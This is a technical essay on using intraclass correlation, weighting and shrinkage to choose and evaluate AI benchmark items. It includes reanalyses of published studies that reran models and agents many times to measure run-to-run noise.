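Each informative item in the two cases contributes 0.01 / 0.49 = 0.0204. A hundred of them contribute 2.04, and the square root of that is the same 1.43 as before. The coin flips contribute nothing because their best weight is 0.

No term in the sum is negative, so even a very noisy item can't lower the attainable z-score. Noisy items do harm only because an ordinary total weights every item equally. In such a total, dropping one item raises z if its share of the noise variance is more than about twice its share of the expected difference. In case 2, each item supplies about 0.5 percent of the noise, whether it is a coin flip or informative. The coin flips should be dropped because they supply none of the difference, while the informative items should be kept because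 each supplies 1 percent of it. An equally noisy item would be worth keeping even if A's pass rate on it were only 3 points above B's, which would put its ICC for these two models below 0.001.

Giving noisy items less weight is often better than either dropping them or counting them fully. Suppose A and B have pass rates of 0.95 and 0.85 on 100 items, and 0.6 and 0.5 on another 100. The expected difference is 0.1 on every item, but the noise variance of that difference is 0.175 per item in the first group and 0.49 in the second. The unweighted total of all 200 items gives a z-score of 2.45. Dropping the noisier half lowers it slightly, to 2.39. Giving the steadier items 2.8 times the weight of the others raises it to 2.78, an improvement that would take about 29 percent more runs to achieve with the unweighted total.

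The rule needs the expected differences, which an evaluator has to estimate from something other than the runs being compared. According to *Powerful Statistical Inference for Nested Data Using Sufficient Summary Statistics*, which deals with combining results from several subjects, a weighted z-test is valid for any non-negative weights as long as they are independent of the effects they multiply. Suppose models A and B each have an independent 50% chance of passing each of 100 items. A will pass about 25 items that B fails. If an evaluator gave weight only to those items, A would win on all of them despite being no better than B.

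Under this rule, if B is expected to do better on an item, the item's best weight is negative, so failing it raises A's total. Negative weighting gives the strongest evidence that the models differ, but the total no longer measures performance. An item that A always passes and B always fails has no noise, so its weight is infinite and it alone determines the result.

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, derive weights that avoid both problems by asking what a benchmark is for. In their model, a designer publishes a weighted score and an AI lab then spends money to raise it. The lab dislikes risk, so a noisy score discourages investment. For a single item, the weight that benefits society most is

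weight = value × improvability / (improvability + risk aversion × noise variance)

Value is what society gains from better performance on the item, and improvability is how far the lab's spending can raise that performance. As the noise falls to zero, the weight approaches the item's value. When the noise term equals the improvability, the weight is half the value. A noisy item can therefore deserve more weight than a steady one if it measures something more valuable. Haupt and colleagues estimated the noise from models trained with different random seeds, not from reruns.

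### When an ICC cut-off comes close

The ICC is closely related to the best-weight rule. For two models, the between variance of an item is d² / 4 and the within variance is v / 2, so

expected difference² / noise variance = 2 × ICC / (1 − ICC)

An item's ICC, computed on the two models under comparison, therefore ranks items by how much they could contribute to z². But the usual cut-offs are too strict. An ICC cut-off of 0.5 requires each item to contribute at least 2 to z², almost as much as all 100 informative items contribute together. An item of medium difficulty would reach that only if one model passed it 85 percent of the time and the other 15 percent, and few items separate two similar models that sharply.

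A lower cut-off can work reasonably well if three conditions hold.

Dropping noisy items can help when the final score weights all items equally. With the best weights there is no reason to drop anything, since the weights already discount the noise. With equal weights, the designer can only include an item or leave it out, and dropping the items with the lowest ICCs removes those whose results are mostly chance.

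The benchmark also needs to measure one ability, so that the better model has the higher expected score on every item. The ICC doesn't depend on the sign of d, so screening by ICC would keep an item that reliably favors the weaker model, for example because its answer key is wrong.

For a single ability, the standard theory of test items offers a simple model, in which the pass rate rises with ability along an S-shaped curve:

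pass rate p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), which is also the noise variance of one model's score. If A's ability exceeds B's by a small amount δ, then d is about δ × p(1 − p) and v is about 2 × p(1 − p). The ratio d / v is about δ / 2 for every item, so equal weights are best here. An item's contribution to z² is about δ² × p(1 − p) / 2, which is largest when p is 0.5. An item that both models pass about half the time contributes about five times as much as one they pass 95 percent of the time.

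If the curve holds, the noisiest items are the most useful for comparing two similar models. A screen based on run-to-run variance alone would drop them first. An ICC computed on closely matched models ranks the items correctly, but all the values are small, so a conventional cut-off would still reject them.

Items differ in how steeply their curves rise. If one item's curve is twice as steep as another's, its best weight is twice as large, whatever its difficulty. An item whose score is a coin flip has a flat curve and gets no weight. A good screen would therefore remove items with flat curves and keep items with steep curves whose difficulty is near the models' level, even though both kinds vary from run to run.

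The last condition concerns the calibration panel, the models whose repeated runs decide which items to keep. It should resemble the models that people will later compare. Suppose the panel consists of a weak, a medium and a strong model:

| Item | Weak | Medium | Strong | Panel ICC | Two newer models | Contribution to their z² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
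| Hard | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.47 |

The screen keeps the easy item, which doesn't separate the newer models, and drops the hard one, which separates them well. This is likely to happen often, because benchmarks stay in use while models improve, and the closest comparisons are usually between the top models.

### When the variation is the finding

All of this assumes the user wants to rank models by their average scores. If the user instead wants to know how often a model fails, variation between runs is part of what they need to measure.

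Suppose that model A always refuses a certain dangerous request, while model B complies once in every 100 attempts. The item's across-models ICC is 0.005, so any reasonable cut-off would remove it. But if B receives the request a million times, it will comply about 10,000 times. Five calibration runs may not reveal the problem, because B has a 95 percent chance of refusing every time, which would make the item look like one that never varies. A safety test needs to keep such items and run them hundreds of times.

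The same applies to ordinary tasks that people rely on software to do unsupervised. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 544 elementary questions, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8 percent.

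Requiring a model to pass every attempt magnifies small failure rates. If a model passes each of four independent attempts 97 percent of the time, it passes all four only 89 percent of the time. This requirement can also reveal differences that a more lenient score hides. Kelly and colleagues report results for twelve models from three companies. The models scored between 98.5 and 100 percent when one success in four tries was enough, but between 18.6 and 92.4 percent when all four tries had to succeed. These models differed almost entirely in how consistently they did things they were all able to do.

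A conventional ICC screen would probably have removed many of these questions. If three models pass an item 96, 97 and 98 percent of the time, its ICC is about 0.002. Kelly and colleagues used nearly the opposite rule, keeping a candidate question only if at least one of five calibration models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

Occasional success can matter as much as occasional failure. Wang describes a model A that solves each problem in a set 10 percent of the time, and a model B that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. B has the higher average, 50 percent to 10. But if a program can check the answers, as with formal proofs, a user can rerun A until it has solved every problem, while B stays at 50 percent. The ICC is 0.82 for the problems B always solves and 0.05 for those it never solves. An ICC cut-off of 0.5 would therefore delete the problems B never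 solves, which are the only ones on which A does better. That would raise B's average to 100 percent and leave A's at 10.

### Telling a faulty item from an unreliable model

Dropping a noisy item is justified when the item itself is at fault, as when a grader marks the same answer right on one run and wrong on the next, or when a question has two reasonable readings and the key accepts only one. Keeping such an item would count errors against the model that it didn't make. Defenders of screening can argue that much of the variation is of this kind, but a low ICC doesn't identify the faulty items, since rare model failures and unstable grading can produce the same pattern of passes and fails. Faults are especially hard to detect statistically in an item that a model passes about half the time, because neither a pass nor a fail is surprising enough to suggest one.

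The grader is the easiest part to check. The evaluator saves the answers from several runs and runs the grader on each answer repeatedly. If an answer's mark changes, the grader is unstable. If no answer's mark changes, the variation comes from the answers, and the next step is to read them.

A pass/fail table records a zero both when the model fails and when the answer key wrongly rejects a correct answer, so telling the two apart requires reading the failed answers. *The Shared Word* (2026), a benchmark of Dutch word puzzles, reports such a check. Two strong models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, had each given three correct answers that differed from the official solution, so the answer key was at fault. In other cases, a model had run out of tokens without answering. The transcripts mostly showed it cycling through the same few candidates without making progress, which is a real failure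 of the model.

When a question is ambiguous, the answers divide into two or more groups, each correct under a different reading. The evaluator can rewrite the question to rule out all but one reading and run it again. If the variation disappears, the wording caused it. If the model still alternates between right and wrong answers, the inconsistency comes from the model.

Human answers can help researchers decide which items to read first. In *HumanVQA* (2026), where people and models answered questions about images, people agreed with one another on 88 percent of the items that both people and models got right, but on only 70 percent of the items that models got right and people missed. Disagreement among people may mean that a question is ambiguous or that the relevant detail is hard to see. The eleven strongest models all correctly answered eighteen items that at least half of the people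 got wrong, which would be unlikely if those questions had no clear answer. Kelly and colleagues dealt with the problem earlier, by accepting only questions that their reviewers judged simple to explain and easy for people without special knowledge.

When inspection finds a fault, repairing the item is usually better than deleting it. A stable grader or a clearer question reduces the noise variance and preserves any real difference the item shows between models, so the item contributes more to z². Deleting the item reduces its contribution to zero.

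## Estimating an item's reliability from few runs and few models

The item ICCs in the examples so far mostly came from true pass rates. A benchmark designer has only results, perhaps five runs from each of ten models, and must estimate each item's across-models ICC from those 50 scores. A common shortcut makes the estimate too high when there are few runs. Even a correct method is very imprecise when there are few models, so a designer who picks the items with the highest estimates from a thousand candidates will pick some whose estimates are high partly by chance.

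### Run noise counted as a difference between models

In the first section's worked example, the between mean square was 46, the within mean square was 7 and the ICC was 0.65. It is tempting to skip the subtraction that led to this result and use the variance of the four observed means, 46 / 3 = 15.3, as the between variance. But each mean still contains some run noise, so for k runs,

expected variance of observed means = between variance + within variance / k

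The shortcut therefore gives 15.3 / 22.3 = 0.69. The worked example subtracted the within mean square first, which removes the extra noise and gives an unbiased estimate of the between variance. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter derives the same correction for estimates of models' abilities, whose variance is too large by the average squared standard error.

With many models, the shortcut overestimates the ICC by about

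(1 − ICC)² / (k + 1 − ICC)

The error is largest for the least reliable items. An item that every model has a 50% chance of passing on each run has a true ICC of 0, but the shortcut gives about 0.33 with two runs and 0.17 with five. Putting observed pass rates into the pass/fail formula, Var(p) / [p̄(1 − p̄)], gives even higher estimates of 0.5 and 0.2.

This bias explains most of a trend in the results of Mustahsan and colleagues, who used the variance of observed means as the between variance. They ran GPT-4o with web search 64 times on the 53 easiest questions in GAIA and reported the across-items ICC for increasing numbers of runs. The last two columns below were calculated from their published table and do not appear in the paper.

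| Runs | Published ICC | Expected if the true ICC is always 0.558 | Published ICC, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.648 | 0.638 | 0.573 |
| 4 | 0.614 | 0.602 | 0.573 |
| 8 | 0.587 | 0.581 | 0.565 |
| 16 | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.562 |
| 32 | 0.567 | 0.564 | 0.561 |
| 64 | 0.561 | 0.561 | 0.558 |

The published ICC falls by 0.087 as runs are added, and the bias alone would make it fall by 0.077. Mustahsan and colleagues recognize that estimates from few runs overstate the variance between questions, but they attribute the fall to regression to the mean. They recommend the number of runs at which the ICC levels off, which is 8 to 16 for the easier questions and about 32 for the hardest. The ICC levels off mainly because the within-question variance divided by the number of runs becomes negligible. Subtracting this term from the estimated variance between questions removes the bias at any number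 of runs.

With the correction, estimates from few runs are no longer systematically too high, but they can still be wrong, so two runs are not enough. On GAIA's 26 hardest questions, the corrected value for GPT-4o is 0.20 with two runs and 0.30 with 64.

The corrected estimator has a smaller bias in the other direction, because a ratio of two unbiased estimates is itself biased. Atenafu, Hamid and colleagues (2012) measured this in *Bias-corrected estimator for intraclass correlation coefficient* by simulating data with a true ICC of 0.5. With ten groups, equivalent to ten models, the average estimate was 0.47 when the group effects were normally distributed and 0.44 when they were strongly skewed. With 50 groups, both averages were within 0.014 of the true value.

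### More models or more runs

For n models with k runs each, the standard error of the estimated ICC is approximately

standard error = (1 − ICC) × (1 + (k − 1) × ICC) × √(2 / [k(k − 1)(n − 1)])

This is Fisher's large-sample approximation in the form the statistician Bonett used to plan reliability studies. Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues (2024) compare it with the alternatives in *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*.

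| Models | Runs each | Attempts per item | Standard error at ICC 0.5 | Standard error at ICC 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.158 | 0.133 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 0.127 | 0.063 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.094 | 0.058 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 0.076 | 0.064 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 0.068 | 0.057 |

At an ICC of 0.5, adding models reduces the standard error much more than adding runs. Even unlimited runs of ten models would leave a standard error of 0.118, because ten models give only a rough estimate of how much models in general differ. At an ICC of 0.1, run noise matters more, and 200 attempts give about the same precision in any of the three arrangements.

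Runs are usually easier to get than models, though. A designer can always rerun a model, but there may not be 50 models in roughly the ability range the benchmark is meant for. Adding much weaker models to reach 50 would change the ICC itself.

An ICC estimated from ten models and five runs of each is imprecise. If the estimate is 0.5, the between mean square is six times the within mean square. The standard method for a 95 percent confidence interval divides this ratio by the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of the F distribution. Here those are 2.45 and 0.285, so the limits for the ratio are 2.45 and 21.0. The formula (ratio − 1) / (ratio + k − 1), where k is the number of runs per model, converts these limits to ICCs of 0.22 and 0.80. The interval runs from "poor" to "good" on Koo and Li's scale.

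Mondal and colleagues compared eight kinds of interval in simulations with 20 to 100 subjects. The F-based interval contained the true value about 95 percent of the time in almost every case. The common interval of ±1.96 standard errors often did not, partly because estimates near 1 have a skewed distribution. The standard error is therefore better for planning a study than for reporting its result.

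Estimating an ICC precisely takes far more subjects than most calibration panels have. For an ICC of 0.7, an F-based confidence interval with an expected width of 0.2 requires 67 subjects measured three times or 47 measured six times. For a 90 percent chance of getting an interval that narrow, a researcher needs 88 subjects measured three times or 60 measured six times. Showing that an ICC is above a cut-off takes even more subjects. If the true ICC is 0.8, a researcher needs 80 subjects measured six times for a 90 percent chance of showing that it is above 0.7.

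Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a standard error of at most 0.03 for the intraclass correlation, which is a sensible target. However, the formula they attribute to Bonett has extra terms in the denominator. For GPT-4o on the 53 easiest GAIA questions with 64 runs, their formula gives a standard error of 0.0007, while the standard formula gives 0.049. With only 53 questions, no number of runs would reduce the standard error to 0.03.

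### Published claims that ignore the uncertainty

Researchers in other fields often draw conclusions from ICC estimates without checking their precision. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Liu, Hong and Tong, 2026) examined test-retest studies published in the brain-imaging journal *NeuroImage* from 2022 to 2024. Of 21 articles that drew conclusions from their own ICCs, only five reported confidence or credible intervals. Ten reported no interval and did no significance test.

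Eleven articles gave enough detail for Liu and colleagues to check the central claims by recalculation, such as that a measure's ICC was above 0.75 or that one measure was more reliable than another. Of the 283 claims, 123 (43 percent) held up. Every claim held up in two of the articles, and none did in two others.

A claim that failed may still be true, because the data may have been too few to establish it. When an article compared two measures taken on the same people, Liu and colleagues didn't have the correlation between the measures, so they set it to zero. This assumption made the test stricter than necessary, so a real difference was harder to confirm. But it can't explain the overall result, because the same share of claims, 43 percent (70 of 164), held up in the articles where they checked only whether single ICCs reached a certain level.

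The same gap between two items' ICCs can be significant near the top of the scale but not in the middle, where estimates are much less precise. In an example from Liu and colleagues with 28 subjects measured twice, ICCs of 0.95 and 0.85 differ significantly (p = 0.04), while 0.75 and 0.65 do not (p = 0.47).

One of the *NeuroImage* articles compared the ICCs of different brain regions as if its 57 regions were independent samples, although all were measured in the same people. A benchmark designer could easily make the same mistake when using 500 item ICCs from one panel of ten models to test whether coding items are more reproducible than maths items. An unusual panel affects all 500 ICCs at once, so treating them as independent makes the result look far more certain than it is.

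Liu and colleagues recommend a bootstrap that resamples whole subjects. For a benchmark, the designer would draw ten models at random from the panel, allowing repeats, and keep all of each model's results together. The designer would then recompute every item's ICC and the difference between the coding and maths averages. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the differences form a confidence interval.

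### Pass/fail scores

The estimates of the between-model and within-model variances remain unbiased when scores are only 0 or 1, because they do not assume a normal distribution. But the ICC can be undefined by chance for items that nearly every model passes or fails. If all ten models have a pass rate of 0.98 on an item, there is a 36 percent chance that all 50 attempts will pass, leaving no variance from which to compute the ICC.

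When an item has only a few failures, its estimated ICC depends heavily on which models they come from. If 48 of the 50 attempts pass, the estimate is −0.02 when the two failures come from different models and 0.25 when they come from the same model. If one model fails all five of its runs and the others never fail, the estimate is 1. *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance*, a study of severe complications in pregnancy, cites a similar warning from earlier work that ICC estimates are unlikely to be reliable for outcomes as rare as maternal death. A designer should treat the ICC of an item with so few failures as unknown instead of recording it as 0 or 1.

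A negative estimate means that the models' averages differ less than we would expect from run noise alone. With five runs, it can be as low as −0.25. Negative estimates don't indicate a calculation error, since about half of all coin-toss items will have one. *Intracluster correlation coefficients for sample size calculations* attributes them to sampling error and replaces them with zero, as researchers often do. That makes sense for a single item, but an average over many items should include the negative values. Otherwise, a set of coin-toss items would appear to have a positive average ICC.

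Confidence intervals are less trustworthy for pass/fail scores. The F-based interval assumes normally distributed errors with the same variance for every model, but the noise variance of a model with pass rate p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a model that passes half the time and 0.0475 for one that passes 95 percent of the time. Mondal and colleagues report that unequal variances distort the underlying F-test more than non-normality does. Bootstrapping over models avoids both assumptions, but it can't make up for having only ten models.

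*Validated Intraclass Correlation Statistics to Test Item Performance Models* (Courrieu, Brand-D'Abrescia and colleagues, 2011), a paper from reading research, describes another method that doesn't assume normality. The method randomly splits participants into two groups, averages each group's response times for each word, and correlates the two sets of averages. It repeats this many times and takes the mean correlation. For a benchmark item, the designer would split each model's runs into two halves and correlate the averages across models. The result is the reliability of an average over half the runs, and the Spearman-Brown formula converts it to the ICC of a single run.

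A pass/fail ICC also depends on how hard the item is, as *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* notes for medical outcomes that are common or rare. Suppose three models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1 on the log-odds scale, and the pass rate follows the S-shaped curve from the previous section. On an item of difficulty 0, their pass rates are 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73, and the ICC is 0.14. On an easier item of difficulty −3, with the same models and the same curve shape, the pass rates are 0.88, 0.95 and 0.98, and the ICC is only 0.03.

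A logistic mixed model removes this dependence by estimating the variance of the models' effects on the log-odds scale. Its ICC is

latent ICC = between variance on the log-odds scale / (between variance on the log-odds scale + π²/3)

In the example, this gives 0.667 / (0.667 + 3.29) = 0.17 for both items. This value does not describe how well the actual pass/fail scores repeat, because the 3.29 is π²/3, the variance of the standard logistic distribution, which stays the same whatever the pass rate. Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth (2017), in *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient*, show that 1 / [p(1 − p)] should replace π²/3 to approximate the ICC of the observed scores. With the example's mean pass rates, the replacement gives 0.14 and 0.04, close to the direct values.

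Latent and ordinary ICCs can differ a great deal. In *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials*, latent ICCs for clinical events among diabetes patients were much larger than ordinary ICCs for the same events. A cut-off chosen for one therefore shouldn't be applied to the other.

Logistic mixed models also need a lot of data. Adam, Twabi and Manda (2021), in *A simulation study for evaluating the performance of clustering measures*, found that their ICC estimates were generally unbiased with at least ten groups of 20 observations. To make the bias negligible, they recommend 300 groups of 50, which for a benchmark would mean 300 models with 50 runs each. With small samples, the fitting procedure may not converge. *A cluster feasibility trial to explore the uptake and use of e-cigarettes* had to use a simpler estimator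 for this reason.

### Luck among the best items

Suppose 1,000 items all have a true ICC of 0.5, and a designer estimates each item's ICC from five runs of each of ten models. If the errors are normal, the F distribution implies that about 100 estimates will be above 0.66 and about ten above 0.77. The designer might keep the top 100 items and believe they are unusually reliable. But their estimates from a new panel of models would average about 0.5, because all 1,000 items are equally reliable.

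The same thing happens at the bottom of the scale. Among 1,000 coin-toss items, about 100 will have estimates above 0.14 and about ten above 0.27. In the previous section, items that helped to separate two similar models had a true ICC of about 0.01. If an item's ICC across the panel is that low, the standard error of its estimate is 0.11, about ten times the ICC. A cut-off low enough to keep such items would therefore also keep many coin-toss items.

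Shrinkage corrects the estimates for this luck by moving each one towards the average:

shrunken estimate = average + weight × (estimate − average)

weight = variance of true ICCs / (variance of true ICCs + squared standard error)

The weight is a reliability, since it is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between items. Suppose the estimates average 0.5 and have a variance of 0.040. The squared standard error is 0.158² = 0.025, which leaves 0.015 as the variance of the true ICCs, so the weight is 0.015 / 0.040 = 0.375. An estimate of 0.80 then shrinks to 0.61, and an estimate of 0.20 rises to 0.39. If the variance of the estimates is no larger than the squared standard error, the weight is zero and the data give no reason to prefer one item to another.

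This version assumes that all the estimates are equally precise, but their standard error depends on the true ICC. Liu and colleagues use a transformation that makes the precision nearly constant:

z = ½ × ln[(1 + (k − 1) × ICC) / (1 − ICC)]

The variance of z is about k / [2(k − 1)(n − 2)] when there are more than two runs. The designer can shrink the z values and then convert them back to ICCs. An estimate of exactly 1 has an infinite z, so the designer has to handle it separately.

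When every item has the same number of models and runs, shrinkage doesn't change their order. A designer who wants the 100 most reliable items will choose the same ones, but will have more realistic estimates of their reliability. Shrinkage does change which items pass a fixed cut-off, and it can change the order if some items have fewer runs than others.

Another safeguard is to choose items using one set of runs and measure their reliability using another. The chance errors that helped an item get chosen will not repeat in the new runs. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter uses the same principle to decide whether a statistical model needs a term for model-by-item interactions, by testing its predictions on runs not used to fit it.

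New runs of the same models remove only part of the chance error in an item's estimated ICC. With ten models, five runs and an ICC of 0.5, the variance of the estimate is 0.025. About 0.014 of that would remain even with unlimited runs, because it comes from which models are in the panel. An item may look reliable because the panel includes two models that are unusually good at it, and they will be just as good at it in the next run.

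To test whether the chosen items also work for other models, the designer has to measure them on models that weren't used to select them. Splitting ten models into two panels of five raises the standard error of each item's ICC from 0.158 to 0.237. This makes the selection worse, but the designer can still use the second panel for an unbiased comparison between the chosen items and a random set of the same size.

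## Studies that run the same model many times

Several recent studies have rerun models often enough to measure run-to-run noise directly. Most report an across-items ICC for each model, and a few report a total-score ICC. None reports an across-models ICC for each question, the coefficient a designer would need to choose items. Their results are still useful for screening because they show which models and items produce the noise and how much an ICC depends on what is being compared.

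### Noise and spread on GAIA and FRAMES

Mustahsan and colleagues ran the most repeats per question. They tested agents on the 165 questions of GAIA, which call for reasoning, calculation and tools, and on 50 questions drawn at random from the 824 in FRAMES, which require facts from several documents. Almost every agent attempted each question 64 times. With that many runs, their estimator's upward bias is less than 0.01.

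Their tables give the between variance and the across-items ICC but leave out the within variance. It follows from the definition of the ICC:

within variance = between variance × (1 − ICC) / ICC

The last column below applies this formula. Both agents could search the web.

| Questions | Agent | Accuracy | ICC | Between variance | Within variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.100 | 0.078 |
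| | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.185 | 0.054 |
| GAIA Level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.119 | 0.061 |
| | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.187 | 0.064 |
| GAIA Level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.019 | 0.043 |
| | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.160 | 0.094 |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 0.174 | 0.063 |
| | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 0.088 | 0.089 |

The recovered values can be checked because, with pass/fail scores, the two variances should add up to about p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the accuracy. They do in all eight rows, to within about 3 percent. For another model in the study, Qwen3-235B on FRAMES, the sum is 0.27 instead of 0.23, so its noise can't be recovered from the published table.

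The ICC can be a misleading measure of consistency, as results on the hardest GAIA questions (Level 3) show. On these 26 questions, the standard deviation of a single-run score is about 4 points for GPT-4o and 6 points for GPT-5, so GPT-5 has more than twice the run-to-run variance. GPT-4o is steadier because it nearly always fails, but this also leaves little spread between questions, which gives it a low ICC of 0.304. Mustahsan and colleagues nevertheless call GPT-4o's single-run results essentially unreliable because of that ICC, and credit GPT-5 with a large gain in consistency.

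On FRAMES, GPT-5 instead has the lower ICC. Its noise is higher than GPT-4o's (0.089 against 0.063), and its spread between questions is half as large. The higher noise alone would have lowered the ICC from GPT-4o's 0.735 to 0.66, and the narrower spread alone would have lowered it to 0.58. Most of the drop therefore comes from the narrower spread, which results from GPT-5 doing well on more of the questions.

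These FRAMES results also test the rule that a developer should trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too. Accuracy rose by 13.8 points while the ICC fell by 0.24, so a developer following the rule would not trust the gain. Yet the gain on these 50 questions is real, since with 64 runs of each agent, run noise gives it a standard error of only 0.7 points. With one run of each agent, the standard error would have been 5.5 points, and GPT-5 would still have scored higher more than 99 percent of the time.

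It is less clear whether the gain would hold on other FRAMES questions. If the two agents' results were independent, the published confidence intervals would imply a standard error of about 7.4 points for the gain, which puts the gain at 1.9 standard errors. Both agents answered the same questions, so the correct standard error is probably smaller, but calculating it requires the pass rates for each question. The ICC doesn't help show whether the gain would hold, because it rises when questions differ more in difficulty, and that variation makes a score on 50 questions a less precise guide to the rest.

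When two agents are equally accurate, the ICC does measure their consistency. Mustahsan and colleagues give the example of two agents that both score 73 percent, one with an ICC of 0.66 and the other with 0.30. Equal accuracy means equal total variance, here 0.197, so the within-item variances must be 0.067 and 0.138, which makes the first agent about twice as consistent. The ICC therefore works as a tiebreaker between agents of similar accuracy, which is how they suggest using it.

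In an appendix, they compare seven models on 50 GAIA questions. GPT-5 scored 59.4 percent with an ICC of 0.745, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 39.7 percent with an ICC of 0.756. They present this as a tension between capability and consistency, but with 50 questions the standard error of each ICC is about 0.04, so the gap of 0.011 is well within sampling error. The recovered noise is also similar, at 0.063 for GPT-5 and 0.059 for Sonnet. Qwen3-235B scored only 13.0 percent and had half the noise of GPT-5, yet its ICC was almost the same, at 0.736.

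### Unstable rankings with moderate ICCs

A ranking can change from run to run even when each model's across-items ICC is respectable. In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 105 mathematics problems three times each at a temperature of 0.7, in English and in Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Across the 32 combinations of model, language and prompt, form (3,1) of the across-items ICC ranged from 0.48 to 0.86, with a mean of 0.68.

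They then compared single-run rankings of the eight models with the ranking by majority vote over all three runs. At least one pair of models changed places in 10 of the 12 cases (apparently three runs under each of the four conditions). The test is strict because one swap among the 28 pairs of models is enough to count, but it is also lenient because the majority vote includes the single run being tested.

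The gap between the top two models shows why swaps are so common. Grok-4 scored 79.7 percent and o3-mini 77.5 percent, and both had ICCs of at least 0.77 in most conditions. At 0.77, the within variance is about 0.04 for each model, and the difference between their single-run scores on 105 problems has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. That is larger than the 2.2-point gap, so o3-mini would score higher in about one run in five. Most of the other models were so far behind Grok-4 that a third run never changed whether the difference was significant.

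The study also reports flip rates, meaning the share of problems on which a model's answer changed across the three runs. GPT-4 models flipped on about 35 percent of problems and Grok-4 on about 10 percent. If a flip means a change between right and wrong, the flip rate leads directly to the noise. Three runs of a problem with pass rate p all agree with probability p³ + (1 − p)³, so

chance of a flip in three runs = 1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p)

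The flip rate therefore estimates three times the within variance, so the within variance is about 0.12 for the GPT-4 models and 0.03 for Grok-4. Grok-4's within variance and its accuracy of 79.7 percent imply an ICC of 0.79, in line with the published range. The flip rate compares the steadiness of two models more directly than the ICC does, because the flip rate doesn't depend on how much the problems differ in difficulty.

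Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues found that going from one run to three reduced the standard error of accuracy by only about 5 percent, and concluded that repeats help rankings more than confidence intervals. The small reduction is hard to accept because they also found that the runs behave almost as if independent, and averaging three independent runs cuts run noise by 42 percent. Rankings become steadier because of this same drop in noise.

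### How many runs separate agent configurations

The largest of these experiments, in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026), repeated runs of whole coding-agent configurations on four scientific tasks: using images to estimate distances to galaxies, answering astronomy questions, recognizing a type of DNA sequence, and predicting how RNA folds. For each task, the agent had access to a published specialist model, which it had to find and run with code it wrote itself.

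They varied five features of the agent: how much information it received about the specialist model, whether it wrote out and kept its reasoning, how strongly the prompt told it to check its work, its time limit (5, 10 or 20 minutes), and which of three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model it used. This gave 432 configurations, and they ran each one five times on each task, for a total of 8,640 runs.

The ICC here is a total-score ICC that measures how well scores distinguish configurations. On the three tasks where the specialist model was worth using, differences between configurations explained 39.4 percent of the variance in scores. The other 60.6 percent came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. Some runs finished but scored no better than a trivial answer would, and a few of these scored so badly that they added greatly to the noise. Without them, the ICC was 0.461.

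| Task | ICC, completed runs | ICC, genuine attempts | Runs needed, completed | Runs needed, genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy distances | 0.333 | 0.362 | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| Astronomy questions | 0.294 | 0.069 | 9.6 | 54 |
| DNA sequences | 0.479 | 0.497 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| RNA folding | 0.457 | 0.352 | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| All but astronomy | 0.394 | 0.461 | 6.2 | 4.7 |

The last two columns apply the Spearman-Brown formula with a target reliability of 0.8. The paper bases its advice that about five runs are enough to compare configurations on these columns. Wiedmann and colleagues warn that leaving out failed attempts selects runs by their outcome and can bias the result. On RNA folding, leaving them out lowered the ICC because some of the real differences between configurations were in how often they failed.

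These figures exclude runs that never finished. About 19 percent of runs hit the time limit and received no score, and 42 percent of configurations finished in some runs but not in others. An ICC computed on completed runs does not measure this inconsistency, which is the most serious kind for a user who needs an answer.

The advice to use five runs also assumes that the configurations differ as much as these did. On the DNA task, average scores with the most and least helpful levels of information were 1.9 standard deviations of run noise apart. With a gap this large between two configurations, about five runs of each would give an 80 percent chance of a significant result. For the instruction telling the model to check its work, the gap was only 0.13 standard deviations, and the same chance of a significant result would take about 900 runs of each configuration. The experiment could estimate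 such small effects because it averaged over more than a hundred configurations at each level.

The amount of noise also varied widely between configurations. On the galaxy task, every completed run that received a full recipe got the same score as the specialist model, whatever the time limit. About nine in ten completed runs that received no information scored no better than a trivial answer. The task's single ICC of 0.333 averages over configurations with no noise and others with a great deal, so it does not accurately describe either kind.

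If we treat the four tasks as items in a small benchmark, their ICCs are the closest these studies come to an item's across-models ICC. All four are below 0.5, so a conventional cut-off would exclude every task. Yet on each of the three tasks in the pooled analysis, information had the largest effect of the five features in at least 99 percent of bootstrap samples. The tasks separated good configurations from bad ones very well once the researchers averaged enough runs.

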